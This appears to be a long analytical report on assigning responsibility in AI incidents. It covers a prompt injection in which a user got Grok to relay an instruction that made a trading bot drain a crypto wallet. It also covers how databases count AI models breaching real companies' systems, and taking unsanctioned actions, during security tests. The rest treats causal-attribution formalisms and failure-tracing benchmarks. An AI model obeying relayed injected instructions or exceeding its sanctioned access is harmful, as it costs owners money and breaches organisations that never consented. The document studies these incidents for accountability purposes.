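The editors' title for the entry is more accurate than the headlines of the two stories behind it. It refers to a "Grok-Linked Trading Bot", so readers at least learn that a second system made the transfer. In Dexerto's headline, the user tricked Grok into sending the money, and Giskard's was about how Grok "got prompt-injected".

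Two of the roles are open to question. xAI appears only as a developer, but it was presumably also running Grok on X when Grok wrote the reply, which would make it a deployer under the guide's definition. It is also hard to say who owned the money. Bankr's developer said that the wallet is controlled by whoever controls the X account, not by Bankr or xAI staff. For an ordinary customer, control of the account would probably also settle who owned the money, but ownership is less clear when a company set up the account for its chatbot. Listing the token holders as victims is reasonable, since the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards and a large sale can lower the price.

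#### What a blockchain explorer can settle

A blockchain is a shared ledger of transactions, and a blockchain explorer is a public website for searching it. For this transfer, an explorer shows the sending and receiving wallets, the token, the amount and the time. Investigators can also trace the tokens to see when the recipient sold them and what the recipient received in return.

The blockchain ledger could probably settle one detail on which the accounts differ. According to the database, the user sent Grok's wallet a membership token before the attack. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified such a token in the wallet, and that the token appears to have expanded what the wallet could do. If someone sent the token on the blockchain, the ledger would show when and from which address.

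A block explorer can't show why Bankrbot acted. The ledger shows a valid transfer, which would look much the same if Grok's operator had requested the payment, a thief had stolen the wallet's key, or a Bankr employee had made a mistake. Wallet addresses don't come with names, so the connection to the X user depends on the posts. The original post is gone, and CryptoSlate could not examine it.

The best evidence about where the chain failed came from Bankr's developer, who said that an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to stop one language model from triggering another. The company lost this block when it rewrote the software, the developer said. Bankr had reason to take the risk seriously because, according to Bankless, a user had manipulated Grok in March 2025 to try to extract trading fees from the same kind of wallet.

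The database's description doesn't mention the missing block. It explains how the user got the instruction to Bankrbot but not why Bankrbot obeyed, so a reader will probably blame the user, Grok or both. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a similar impression. Its machine-written text describes the attacker as "tricking" both bots and attributes the loss to a malfunction of "the AI system", in the singular. The loss would not have happened without Grok's reply, but Grok had only translated a message and passed it on, as the user asked. Bankr had allowed its bot to spend money on the basis of a public post.

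### Counting the test breaches

The number of entries for breaches during hacking tests depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic's three incidents at Irregular have separate entries in the AI Incident Database: 1627 for Claude Opus 4.7, 1628 for Claude Mythos 5 and 1629 for the internal research model. Meta's breach is entry 1649. The database's *AI agent systems* page also lists a single entry, 1700, for a test in which Google's Gemini reportedly accessed protected systems at three real companies.

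Claude and Gemini each reached three organisations, but Anthropic has three entries and Google has one. The editors' rules may justify the difference. Anthropic had published details of the model, method and outcome for each incident, so the editors could document each one separately, whereas Google's entry rests on a single report. But a company can therefore raise its own total by disclosing more.

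| Unit of counting | Anthropic | Meta | Google | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database entries | 3 | 1 | 1 | Anthropic |
| Attached reports, added up | 48 | 3 | 1 | Anthropic |
| Outside organisations reached | 3 | 1 | 3 | Anthropic and Google |
| Developers with any such breach | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| Causes, if the open connection at Irregular is one cause | 1, shared with Meta | 1, shared with Anthropic | Unknown | No ranking |
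| Causes, if only the clash of names is a shared cause | 3, one shared with Meta | 1, shared with Anthropic | Unknown | Anthropic, at least over Meta |

The figure of 48 reports is the least meaningful. Anthropic's three entries have sixteen reports each, but these are probably mostly the same articles, because Anthropic announced all three incidents in one post.

Counting by cause changes the number of incidents as well as the order of the companies. If the unintended internet connection in Irregular's tests is one cause, the Anthropic and Meta entries become a single incident involving two developers with the same contractor. If the shared cause is the match between a fictional company's name and a real web address, only entries 1627 and 1649 merge. Google's entry adds another cause unless its test had the same fault. The five entries could therefore represent one to four causes. OpenAI's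 breach at Irregular would be part of the merged incident under either definition.

In the AI Incident Database, Anthropic's entries list it as both developer and deployer, and Meta's entries do the same for Meta. This is accurate enough, but the four fields have no place to record a fault that several entries share. Editors use a general tag, "AI evaluation organizations", which appears alongside incidents 1627 and 1628. They can also link entries as related, but neither the tag nor the links affect a company's incident total.

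The OECD's monitor also has at least three entries that cover Anthropic's breaches, though for quite different reasons.

- The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated 30 July, treats all three breaches as one incident.
- The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), dated 10 August, combines OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and blames a misconfigured environment managed by Irregular.
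- The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) appeared on 1 September, the day after Anthropic published an update on its safety work, and covers the same three breaches again.

The AI Incident Database counts three events once each, while the OECD's monitor counts the whole group of three events three times. Both totals are three, so anyone who compared only the totals would think the databases agreed.

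The August entry comes closest to counting incidents by cause, and it mentions the contractor. But it gives a single explanation for them all, although Anthropic described three different test scenarios.

A shared entry can also hide differences between developers. Entry 1633 covers the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the editors correctly recorded a government agency as the deployer. The entry adds one incident to each developer's total, even though Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

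All three Anthropic entries carry the date of the company's announcement, 30 July, so a chart based on them would show three breaches on one day. The OECD places the breaches between April and July. Under the guide, editors should prefer the date of the event if they can establish it.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure. They add that totals can change without a new incident when editors merge two names for the same company. A rough rate for Anthropic is six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A fair ranking would need equivalent rates for Meta and Google, from tests of similar difficulty.

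### What happens after someone has a name

Even a correct developer field may have little effect. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025. They sorted the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether they were the same organisation, and labelled the groups harmed. They then read the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged at least one report as a response, and compared similar incidents with and without responses.

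Both developer and deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents, and in almost 45% they were the same organisation. Neither was known in 9.4%, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes.

| Developer and deployer | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely. This is not very surprising, because the responses to anonymous deepfakes came from victims, schools, police and legislators rather than from the makers. Only five of the 163 tagged reports met the database's own definition of a response, which requires an official acknowledgement from a developer or deployer.

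The study is therefore decent evidence that the public may demand action when nobody can identify who was responsible. It is much weaker evidence on whether correct attribution makes a company accountable for what it did, and its 29% figure represents only about fourteen of 48 incidents.

The study's examples of blame-shifting are more useful for shared incidents. When journalists or regulators pressed a company, it often blamed a third party or the user. After *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of publishing AI-generated articles under fake authors' names, its publisher said a supplier had provided the articles and promised that humans wrote them. The developer of a sepsis-prediction system with high error rates said hospitals could adjust it. Meta's statement about Irregular fits this pattern. Where another business had deployed a large technology company's language model, Richards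 and colleagues found no response from the technology company.

They concede that the database has fallen short of its original purpose, which was to help engineers avoid one another's mistakes. News stories rarely explain how a system worked or why it failed, and even the five official responses lacked the necessary technical detail. Their percentages also don't describe AI incidents in general, because the database depends on what English-language media choose to cover and on a few people who submit hundreds of reports.

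The AI Incident Database attaches Anthropic's account of its three incidents to entry 1627 as a "post-incident response". Unlike the earlier responses, the account is detailed enough to separate what each model did from the contents of the prompt and the access the network allowed. But readers have to open the document to learn this, because the entry's short description omits the mistaken statement that there was no internet access.

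### Why companies stay away

Sean McGregor, who founded the database, had hoped that companies would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the absence of these records mainly on American liability law. People who sue for damages have to prove harm, and a company that writes a candid account of a harm may have to give it to their lawyers. The people who know most about a failure therefore have a strong reason not to record it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the outcome.

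This is plausible, although McGregor argues from incentives and offers no testimony from companies that decided to stay silent. Within about six weeks of that post, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had publicly acknowledged breaches by their models. These disclosures suggest that liability does not always stop companies from reporting, though they are compatible with McGregor's argument, since he thinks security incidents are the easiest kind to report because security teams already have habits of disclosure.

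McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer but would do little for attribution, because the evidence of who did what would stay inside the company.

Defenders of the public databases can argue that an imperfect record is better than none, and for finding cases this seems right. The AI Incident Database keeps its sources attached, so a reader who doubts the roles in incident 1556 can check them. It also lets researchers find Anthropic's and Meta's breaches in one place and notice that they might be related. Paeth and colleagues point out that uncertainty has not stopped aviation or cybersecurity from recording incidents. However, aviation investigators examine the wreckage before they write the record, while an AI incident editor usually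 has only press coverage.

The reply is much weaker when people treat the fields as measurements. A wrong name in a developer field can affect every later count, not just the readers of one story. It can also affect other projects that use the data, such as MIT's incident tracker, which runs a language model over the database's reports to rate each incident's severity and list possible causes. If the reports never mention a missing safeguard or an open connection, anything the model outputs about it can only be a guess. For ranking companies by safety, having no total would be better than using one that favours whichever company disclosed the least.

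## Methods for dividing causation among several contributors

A database entry can list every company in a chain but has no field for how much each contributed to the harm. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed several methods for measuring contribution, mostly on small cases such as elections, forest fires and broken bottles. These methods give exact answers, but the answers differ because the methods measure different things.

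### Where the but-for test fails

The simplest method is the but-for test. Every link in Marta's chain passes it, but in other cases no link does.

Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each run an agent that checks invoices. A fake invoice for €30,000 will be paid if at least two of the agents approve it. If only Ash's and Birch's agents approve it, each approval is a but-for cause, because withholding either one would have stopped the payment.

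If all three agents approve the payment, none of the approvals is a but-for cause, because any two would have been enough to release the money. Without Cedar's mistake, the test would have identified the companies Ash and Birch as causes.

If two agents leak the same password to a thief, preventing only one leak would not have kept the password from the thief. Checking whether the harm would have happened without a given leak therefore identifies neither agent as a cause. Benchmarks that look for a decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, have the same problem, because the failure would still have happened if only one of the leaks had been corrected.

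*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested two methods of identifying causes in a simulation of payment systems where messages could arrive late or not at all. Sharma planted 70 cases in which either of two faults was enough to cause a loss. Repairing one fault at a time, which is the but-for test in practice, identified the cause in none of them. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss identified the cause in all 70. Among episodes with infrastructure losses that Sharma had not planted, 5.6% had faults that the one-at-a-time method missed completely. That rate depends on how the simulator generates faults, so it doesn't show how common such cases are in real payment systems.

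The but-for test also fails when one cause produces an outcome just before another would have. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses an example from the philosophical literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Similarly, if two agents find the same unprotected account and one empties it seconds before the other tries, the but-for test does not identify the first agent as a cause of the loss, because the second would have taken the money anyway.

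### Actual causes in a structural model

A structural causal model describes a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how some depend on others. For the fake invoice, let A, B and C equal 1 if Ash's, Birch's and Cedar's agents, respectively, approve it, and 0 if they reject it. Let P equal 1 if the payment goes out. The model needs only one equation, which sets P = 1 when A + B + C is at least 2, and P = 0 otherwise. An investigator can then set any variable to a chosen value and work out what would have followed. The model leaves out the causes of each agent's vote, treating them as part of the "context".

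In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event rather than a general pattern such as smoking causing cancer. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some allowable change to the other factors. Ash's approval qualifies because the payment would have depended on it if Cedar had rejected the invoice.

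Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition in symbols. Slightly simplified, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M and context u, if three conditions hold:

1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the factor and the outcome really occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that:
   - (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W at w, changing X prevents the outcome.
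   - (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z ← z*] φ, where Z is any selection of the variables outside W and z* are the values they really had. With X back at its real value, the outcome returns.
3. X = x is minimal, so it contains nothing irrelevant.

Here ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context, ← means "set by hand to", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". To test Ash's approval, the investigator takes A as X and C as W, and sets C to 0. If A is also set to 0, only Birch approves and P = 0. If A is set back to 1, P = 1. The same reasoning works for Birch and Cedar, so all three approvals are actual causes.

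The second half of condition 2 separates Suzy from Billy, provided that the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that variable at its actual value, "no", Billy's throw can't break the bottle even when Suzy doesn't throw, so it fails the test. In the case of the emptied account, the matching variable is whose transfer the bank carried out, and an investigator would need the bank's log to determine its value.

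Halpern's 2015 paper tightened the definition. Under the modified version, an investigator may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Cedar did approve the invoice, so Ash's approval is no longer a cause by itself. Any two of the approvals together are a cause, because changing both would have stopped the payment, and each approval is "part of a cause". Halpern considers it an advantage that the modified definition can distinguish a forest fire that needed both lightning and a dropped match from one that either could have started. The modified version may well suit an investigator who wants to describe the fake invoice accurately in one sentence, but it is less useful to someone who has to name a single company on a form.

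Contributions can also be unequal. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Cause under the modified definition |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company separately |
| 80 kg | Company A only |
| 50 kg | The two companies together, but neither separately |

In the 80-kilogram case, the original definition counts company B as a cause if company A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. Halpern is unsure what the right answer is, and it does seem odd for B's status to depend on which amounts A could have dumped. The same problem would arise if two operators' agents overloaded the same website. To resolve it, an investigator would have to find out how much traffic the site could handle and how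 much each operator sent.

### Degree of responsibility

An actual cause is all or nothing, so the definition can't express the feeling that a voter matters less in a landslide than in a close election. Chockler and Halpern therefore defined a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause at all has responsibility 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has responsibility 1.

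When all three agents approve the fake invoice, Ash's approval would be decisive only if one of the other agents rejected it. So k = 1, and each company has responsibility 1/2. When only Ash and Birch approve, k = 0 and each of them has responsibility 1.

The modified definition of cause needs a different formula. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use 1/k, where k is the number of variables that have to change together plus the number that the investigator has to hold fixed. For three approvals, two have to change and none has to stay fixed, so the answer is again 1/2.

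"Responsibility" is a technical term here and has little to do with fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out each party's intentions and alternative actions, though they consider both necessary for moral judgments. In the payment from the first section, Marta's request and the assistant's failure to check the account number each have a responsibility of 1.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value began in economics as a fair way to divide profit that several producers had earned together. Applied to harm, it divides a fixed total among the contributors.

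Each company's share of the loss from the fake invoice is an average over every order in which the approvals could arrive. In each order, the company whose approval releases the payment is assigned the whole loss. Three approvals can arrive in six orders. The second approval always releases the payment, and each company comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a share of 1/3. If only Ash and Birch approve, each comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a share of 1/2.

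The general formula for contributor i among n contributors is:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the harm that a group produces. In the example, v is 1 for any group with at least two approvals and 0 for smaller ones. Ash makes a difference only to the groups {Birch} and {Cedar}, each with a weight of 1/6, so Ash's share is again 1/3.

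| Case | Company | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Share of €30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three approve | Each company | No | 1/2 | 1/3 | €10,000 |
| Ash and Birch approve | Ash, Birch | Yes | 1 | 1/2 | €15,000 |
| Ash and Birch approve | Cedar | No | 0 | 0 | €0 |

Degree of responsibility measures how close a company was to being able to stop the payment alone, while the Shapley share is the part of the loss assigned to that company when the shares must add up to the whole. The sum of the degrees of responsibility has no useful meaning, since it is 1.5 when all three companies approve and 2 when only two do. Describing Ash as "50% responsible" in a report because its degree of responsibility is 0.5 would mislead nearly all readers, who would assume that Birch and Cedar shared the other 50%.

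Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found the same kind of double counting when testing a tool that re-runs an agent from a chosen step to see whether the outcome changes. In a synthetic case where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, the steps' separately measured effects added up to more than the true total. Their Shapley shares, 0.44 and 0.45, added up to nearly the true total of 0.91.

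The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets three plausible requirements, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) list in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. The shares must add up to the blame on the whole group, renaming the parties must not change the result, and a party that contributes more to every possible group must not receive a smaller share.

A philosopher could reject the first requirement. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. This seems right for some agent incidents, such as those in which every component performed as expected. But an insurer with a €30,000 bill still has to divide it, and using a rule with known properties is better than guessing.

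### Adding ability and knowledge

Ash, Birch and Cedar have equal shares because the model treats them as interchangeable. Other versions of these measures take into account what each party could have done.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Their Shapley formula gives the first car 0.64 and the second 0.24. The remaining 0.12 goes to neither car, because it is the chance of a crash even if both had braked. If several companies all failed to use their fraud checks, a version of this formula for agents would give a larger share to the company with the better check.

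Friedenberg and Halpern also consider how much each contributor would have had to sacrifice to act differently. In their example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone agrees should pass. One member could have changed her vote with less sacrifice than another, so she gets more blame (0.120 against 0.073). A member who voted for the bill still gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. If Cedar's agent had rejected the fake invoice but Cedar had not warned Ash and Birch, this measure could assign Cedar a little blame, although Cedar's plain Shapley share would be zero.

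Chockler and Halpern account for what a party knew through a separate "degree of blame", which is the party's average responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting. Suppose Ash believed that Birch's and Cedar's agents would each independently catch 90% of fake invoices.

| What Ash thought might happen (invented numbers) | Probability | Ash's responsibility | Product |
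|---|---|---|---|
| Both others reject | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| One other approves | 18% | 1 | 0.18 |
| Both others approve | 1% | 1/2 | 0.005 |
| Ash's degree of blame | | | 0.185 |

Now suppose all three agents run on the same model and miss the same fakes. If Ash had known this, it would have expected the other two to approve whatever its own agent approved, and its degree of blame would be 0.5. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known than what they knew. For Ash, the dispute would be over whether a careful company asks which model its partners use, which the formula can't determine.

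*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports some experimental evidence that degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. This evidence supports using the measure to rank contributors more than it supports the exact fractions. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) likewise notes that the number may have no meaning on its own, even when it ranks causes correctly.

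### Asking which controls failed

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). An investigator using CAST identifies the controls that should have prevented the loss, including rules, software checks and human supervision, and asks why they were inadequate. The method does not divide up the harm, and it is designed to avoid apportioning blame.

For the fake invoice, a CAST investigator might ask who decided that €30,000 could go out without human approval, why all three agents checked the same document and nobody phoned the supplier, and whether anyone had noticed that the agents shared a model. Naming Ash, Birch or Cedar would not naturally answer any of these questions, and the fault may lie in the agreement between the three agents.

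The tests at Irregular are the best argument for this approach. The four companies disagreed about fault, but an engineer could close the internet connection without waiting for them to agree on their shares. In the Hugging Face case, too, the most useful question may be why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. Assigning each agent a share of the attack would not help answer it.

Safety researchers doubt that blame prevents accidents. Reason (1997) argued that habitually responding with "blame and train" may leave a system no safer while reassuring people that they have done something. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) reports that international regulators are still concerned about how well organisations learn from incidents, and encourages a culture of learning instead of blame.

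One objection to analysing failed controls is that it can leave no one answerable. Ash, Birch and Cedar could all welcome a report that criticised their shared approval process and promise to improve it, yet not compensate the victim for the €30,000 loss. According to notes on his work, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker replies that there is no evidence that a systems approach dilutes personal accountability, and that practitioners often feel great responsibility when things go wrong. This is a fair point about nurses and pilots, but it is much less convincing for companies, which don't feel responsibility as people do and whose lawyers may advise them to admit nothing.

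CAST can help hold someone to account because it identifies which organisation was in charge of each control. A regulator or court could use those findings to decide who should pay. But companies may be less candid with an investigator if they expect this, so there is a good case for giving the investigation and the decision about who should pay to different people.

### Getting the chain right

All of these methods start from somebody's description of the chain, and a mistake in that description can change the result completely. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that a model of Sam's lung cancer with no variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as the cause.

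Suppose the three agents all relied on one supplier database, which contained a false record. If an investigator adds the database to the model, it becomes a but-for cause with responsibility 1, because a correct record would have led all three agents to reject the invoice. The loss now requires the false record and at least two uncritical approvals, so the database gets a Shapley share of 1/2 and each company's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6. An investigator who didn't know about the database would have divided its half among the three companies and had no reason to suspect an error.

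Sharma's simulation shows the same effect in dollars. A method that could vary only the agent's own steps attributed the loss to the agent in all 365 planted cases where the infrastructure was at fault, wrongly assigning it $114,383.40 in losses. Sharma says this error was inevitable because the method could not represent a lost message. The experiment measured how much loss this omission misattributed in that simulation. In one case, a merchant lost $28 because one message never arrived and another arrived out of order. The correct division was $14 to each message. The agent-only method instead attributed the loss to the agent's failure to ship the goods immediately, although the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid.

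Sharma's agents were simple programs that behave identically every time. Language models can behave differently on each run, so Shah's tool has to re-run each step many times and report probabilities. Shah also excludes real tools with side effects, because re-running a payment step, for example, would send the payment again. The method is harder to apply to a chain that crosses several companies, because Ash can re-run its own agent but not Birch's or Cedar's.

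### Deciding what each party should have done

An accurate model still isn't enough, because many causes of an incident are things that someone failed to do, and a model that includes every such omission counts almost everyone as a cause. For example, Marta's bank could have phoned her, the roofer could have checked the web page that morning, and Marta could have paid in cash.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that structural equations alone do not capture causation, and added a theory of what normally happens. On this view, the assistant's failure to confirm a new payee stands out as a cause if assistants normally confirm new payees, while Marta's request does not because it was not unusual. Without some such adjustment, the results can be absurd. Marta's loss has five but-for causes, and if they are the only contributors in the model, each has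 a Shapley share of 1/5. Her own request would be assigned €80 of the €400 that the stranger took from her.

Agents are new, and there may be no settled view of what they or their operators normally do. Developer A might say that checking account numbers is the assistant company's job, while the assistant company might say it is Developer A's. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that a modeller's choices make judgments of actual causation subjective. BSPS's *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's later book, observes that a formula suited to machines can clash with intuition in legal and everyday cases, where moral views affect what people are willing to call a cause.

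Halpern (2014) regards the dependence on a model as a strength, since the parties can then argue about which model best describes the world. This is persuasive when they disagree about facts, such as whether Cedar's agent saw the false record. When they disagree about duties, they can use a model to pinpoint the disagreement, but they will need a contract, an industry standard or a law to resolve it. CAST also depends on a judgment about duties, because an investigator can't call a control inadequate without some idea of what an adequate one would have been.

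## Tests of automated failure tracing in agent systems

Every method for dividing causation needs someone to describe the chain of events first, and reading one long log can take a skilled developer tens of minutes. Researchers have therefore tested whether AI can do some of the reading. An automated tracer receives the log of a failed run and must identify the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong. Most of this work is meant for developers repairing their own systems, so the tests are easier than a real incident in several ways.

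### Who&When and the decisive error

Who&When, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for this task. It contains 184 logs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on a question and failed. Of the logs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and 126 from teams that a program assembled for each question. Experts labeled each log with the one agent and one step responsible for the failure, and reviewed the labels in several rounds until they agreed.

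The step they looked for is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use:

i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

Here τᵢ is the run that would have followed if the agent at step i had acted correctly, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*.

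In Marta's case, either the assistant or the payment agent could have saved the money by properly checking the account number. The assistant acted first, so its step counts as the decisive error. Choosing the earliest step guarantees a single answer, but it doesn't show that the assistant contributed more than the payment agent.

Experts often disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 logs from the two kinds of system that Who&When used, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another might think it was fine to start by writing code.

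The original study tested three ways of prompting a language model:

- All-at-once gives the model the whole log and asks for the agent and the step.
- Step-by-step reveals the log gradually and asks after each step whether the error has occurred, stopping at the first yes.
- Binary search asks which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the question on that half.

All-at-once identified the agent most accurately, at 53.5%, and step-by-step identified the step most accurately, at 14.2%. Liao and colleagues report what random guessing would achieve on each part of the benchmark. Weighted by the number of logs, their figures average about 24% for the agent and 14% for the step, so the early tracers beat chance at identifying the agent but did hardly better than chance at identifying the step.

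### Full and partial traces

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures using such logs. An agent that gives a wrong figure may have misread a correct source or repeated a wrong one, and its output looks the same either way.

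The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems: Magentic-One, Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components. A relay between each system and its language model copied everything that passed through. Each trace includes the agents' inputs, outputs, tool calls and configuration, as well as the design of the system. Three experienced developers labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Agreement between their first independent labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

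Chen and colleagues then took information away from the tracer. The results below are for a tracer that can look up individual steps as it reasons.

| What the tracer could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or system design | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that full traces improved accuracy by 22% for identifying the agent and 76% for identifying the step, and concludes that finding the step depends more on complete information. These are relative gains. In percentage points they are almost the same, at 12 for the agent and 13 for the step. Even with full traces, the tracer chose the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time.

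Another test used a tracer that could re-run the system. The tracer picked up to three suspicious steps, replayed the run up to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and in identifying the responsible agent by less than one percentage point. Watching only three steps limits random variation, but the test can't show that the whole task would have succeeded.

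In these tests, the tracer was given the correct answer to the task or the result of the code's tests. Without this information, the look-up tracer's accuracy fell to 59% for identifying the agent at fault and 26% for identifying the step. Early errors were also much harder to find, possibly because a planning mistake can look harmless until something fails much later. In Magentic-One, accuracy in identifying the step was 8% when the error was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third.

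#### A different decisive step

TraceElephant defines the decisive step slightly differently from Who&When, as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking into account who was supposed to catch mistakes. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to check facts misses the error, the checker's step is decisive, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

If the payment company had explicitly agreed to check new payees, the assistant would still be responsible for Marta's loss under the Who&When definition, but the payment agent would be responsible under TraceElephant's. Neither answer gets the facts wrong, but reporting only that "a tracer identified Developer B's agent" omits which definition was used, and that choice may have determined the answer.

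### A small model trained on failures

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a specialised model instead of prompting a general one. ASCon has fewer than 10 million parameters, far fewer than a language model. It first turns the text of each step into a list of numbers and links the steps in order, starting with the user's request. It processes what came before and after each step separately, because earlier steps help show whether the step was wrong and later ones show what it led to. It then combines each agent's steps into a profile of that agent, links the agents that handed work to one another, and feeds the profiles back into the steps. Finally, it estimates the probability that each agent and each step is at fault, and picks the agent and the step with the highest probabilities.

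The main data came from TracerTraj, with 3,208 runs for training and 790 for testing. *AgenTracer*, which produced the collection, labelled the runs by replaying them with changes and by planting faults. ASCon found the right agent in 81.0% of the test runs and the right step in 63.3%. The best competitor, StepFinder, scored 75.2% and 52.7%.

Removing parts of ASCon made it less accurate. Step accuracy fell by 5.1 points when an ordinary network replaced the one that separates before from after, and by the same amount when the step scores left out agent profiles. Removing the mechanism that selects an agent's most informative steps lowered agent accuracy by 5.6 points. But the complete model's step accuracy was 66.2% in this comparison and 63.3% in the main one, so differences of two or three points probably mean little.

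When Jiang and colleagues ran ASCon on Who&When without retraining it, its accuracy fell to 45.7% for the agent and 20.1% for the step, which is not far above guessing. The model had evidently learned much more about the kinds of failure in its training data than about failures in general.

ASCon was more useful as an input to a large language model than on its own. Working separately, ASCon found 20.1% of the steps in Who&When and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 22.3%. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro also received ASCon's probabilities, it found 43.5%, perhaps because a shortlist of likely steps helps even when the first one is wrong.

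### Following an error through the log

Liao and colleagues returned to language models but gave them a more structured procedure, called EMFA. It has five stages:

1. Find where the failure became visible, usually in the final answer.
2. Divide the run into subtasks and record which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. Trace that information back from the failure, then go forward again and mark where each error began, spread, changed or was corrected. Separately, look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
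4. Choose up to two suspects from the spreading errors and up to two from the loops.
5. Ask the model which suspect's correction would have prevented the failure.

The third stage distinguishes EMFA from earlier methods. A log may contain several mistakes that somebody corrected and several wrong statements that only repeat an earlier one, and a model that searches for anything suspicious can easily pick one of those.

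EMFA identified the agent responsible for the failure in 74.1% of the 58 Magentic-One logs and the step responsible in 32.8%. On the other 126 logs, it identified the agent in 66.7% and the step in 50.0%. It beat the previous best methods at identifying the step by 3.45 percentage points on the Magentic-One logs, a difference of two logs, and by 4.40 points on the others. An older method, CHIEF, was still slightly better at identifying the agent on the larger set.

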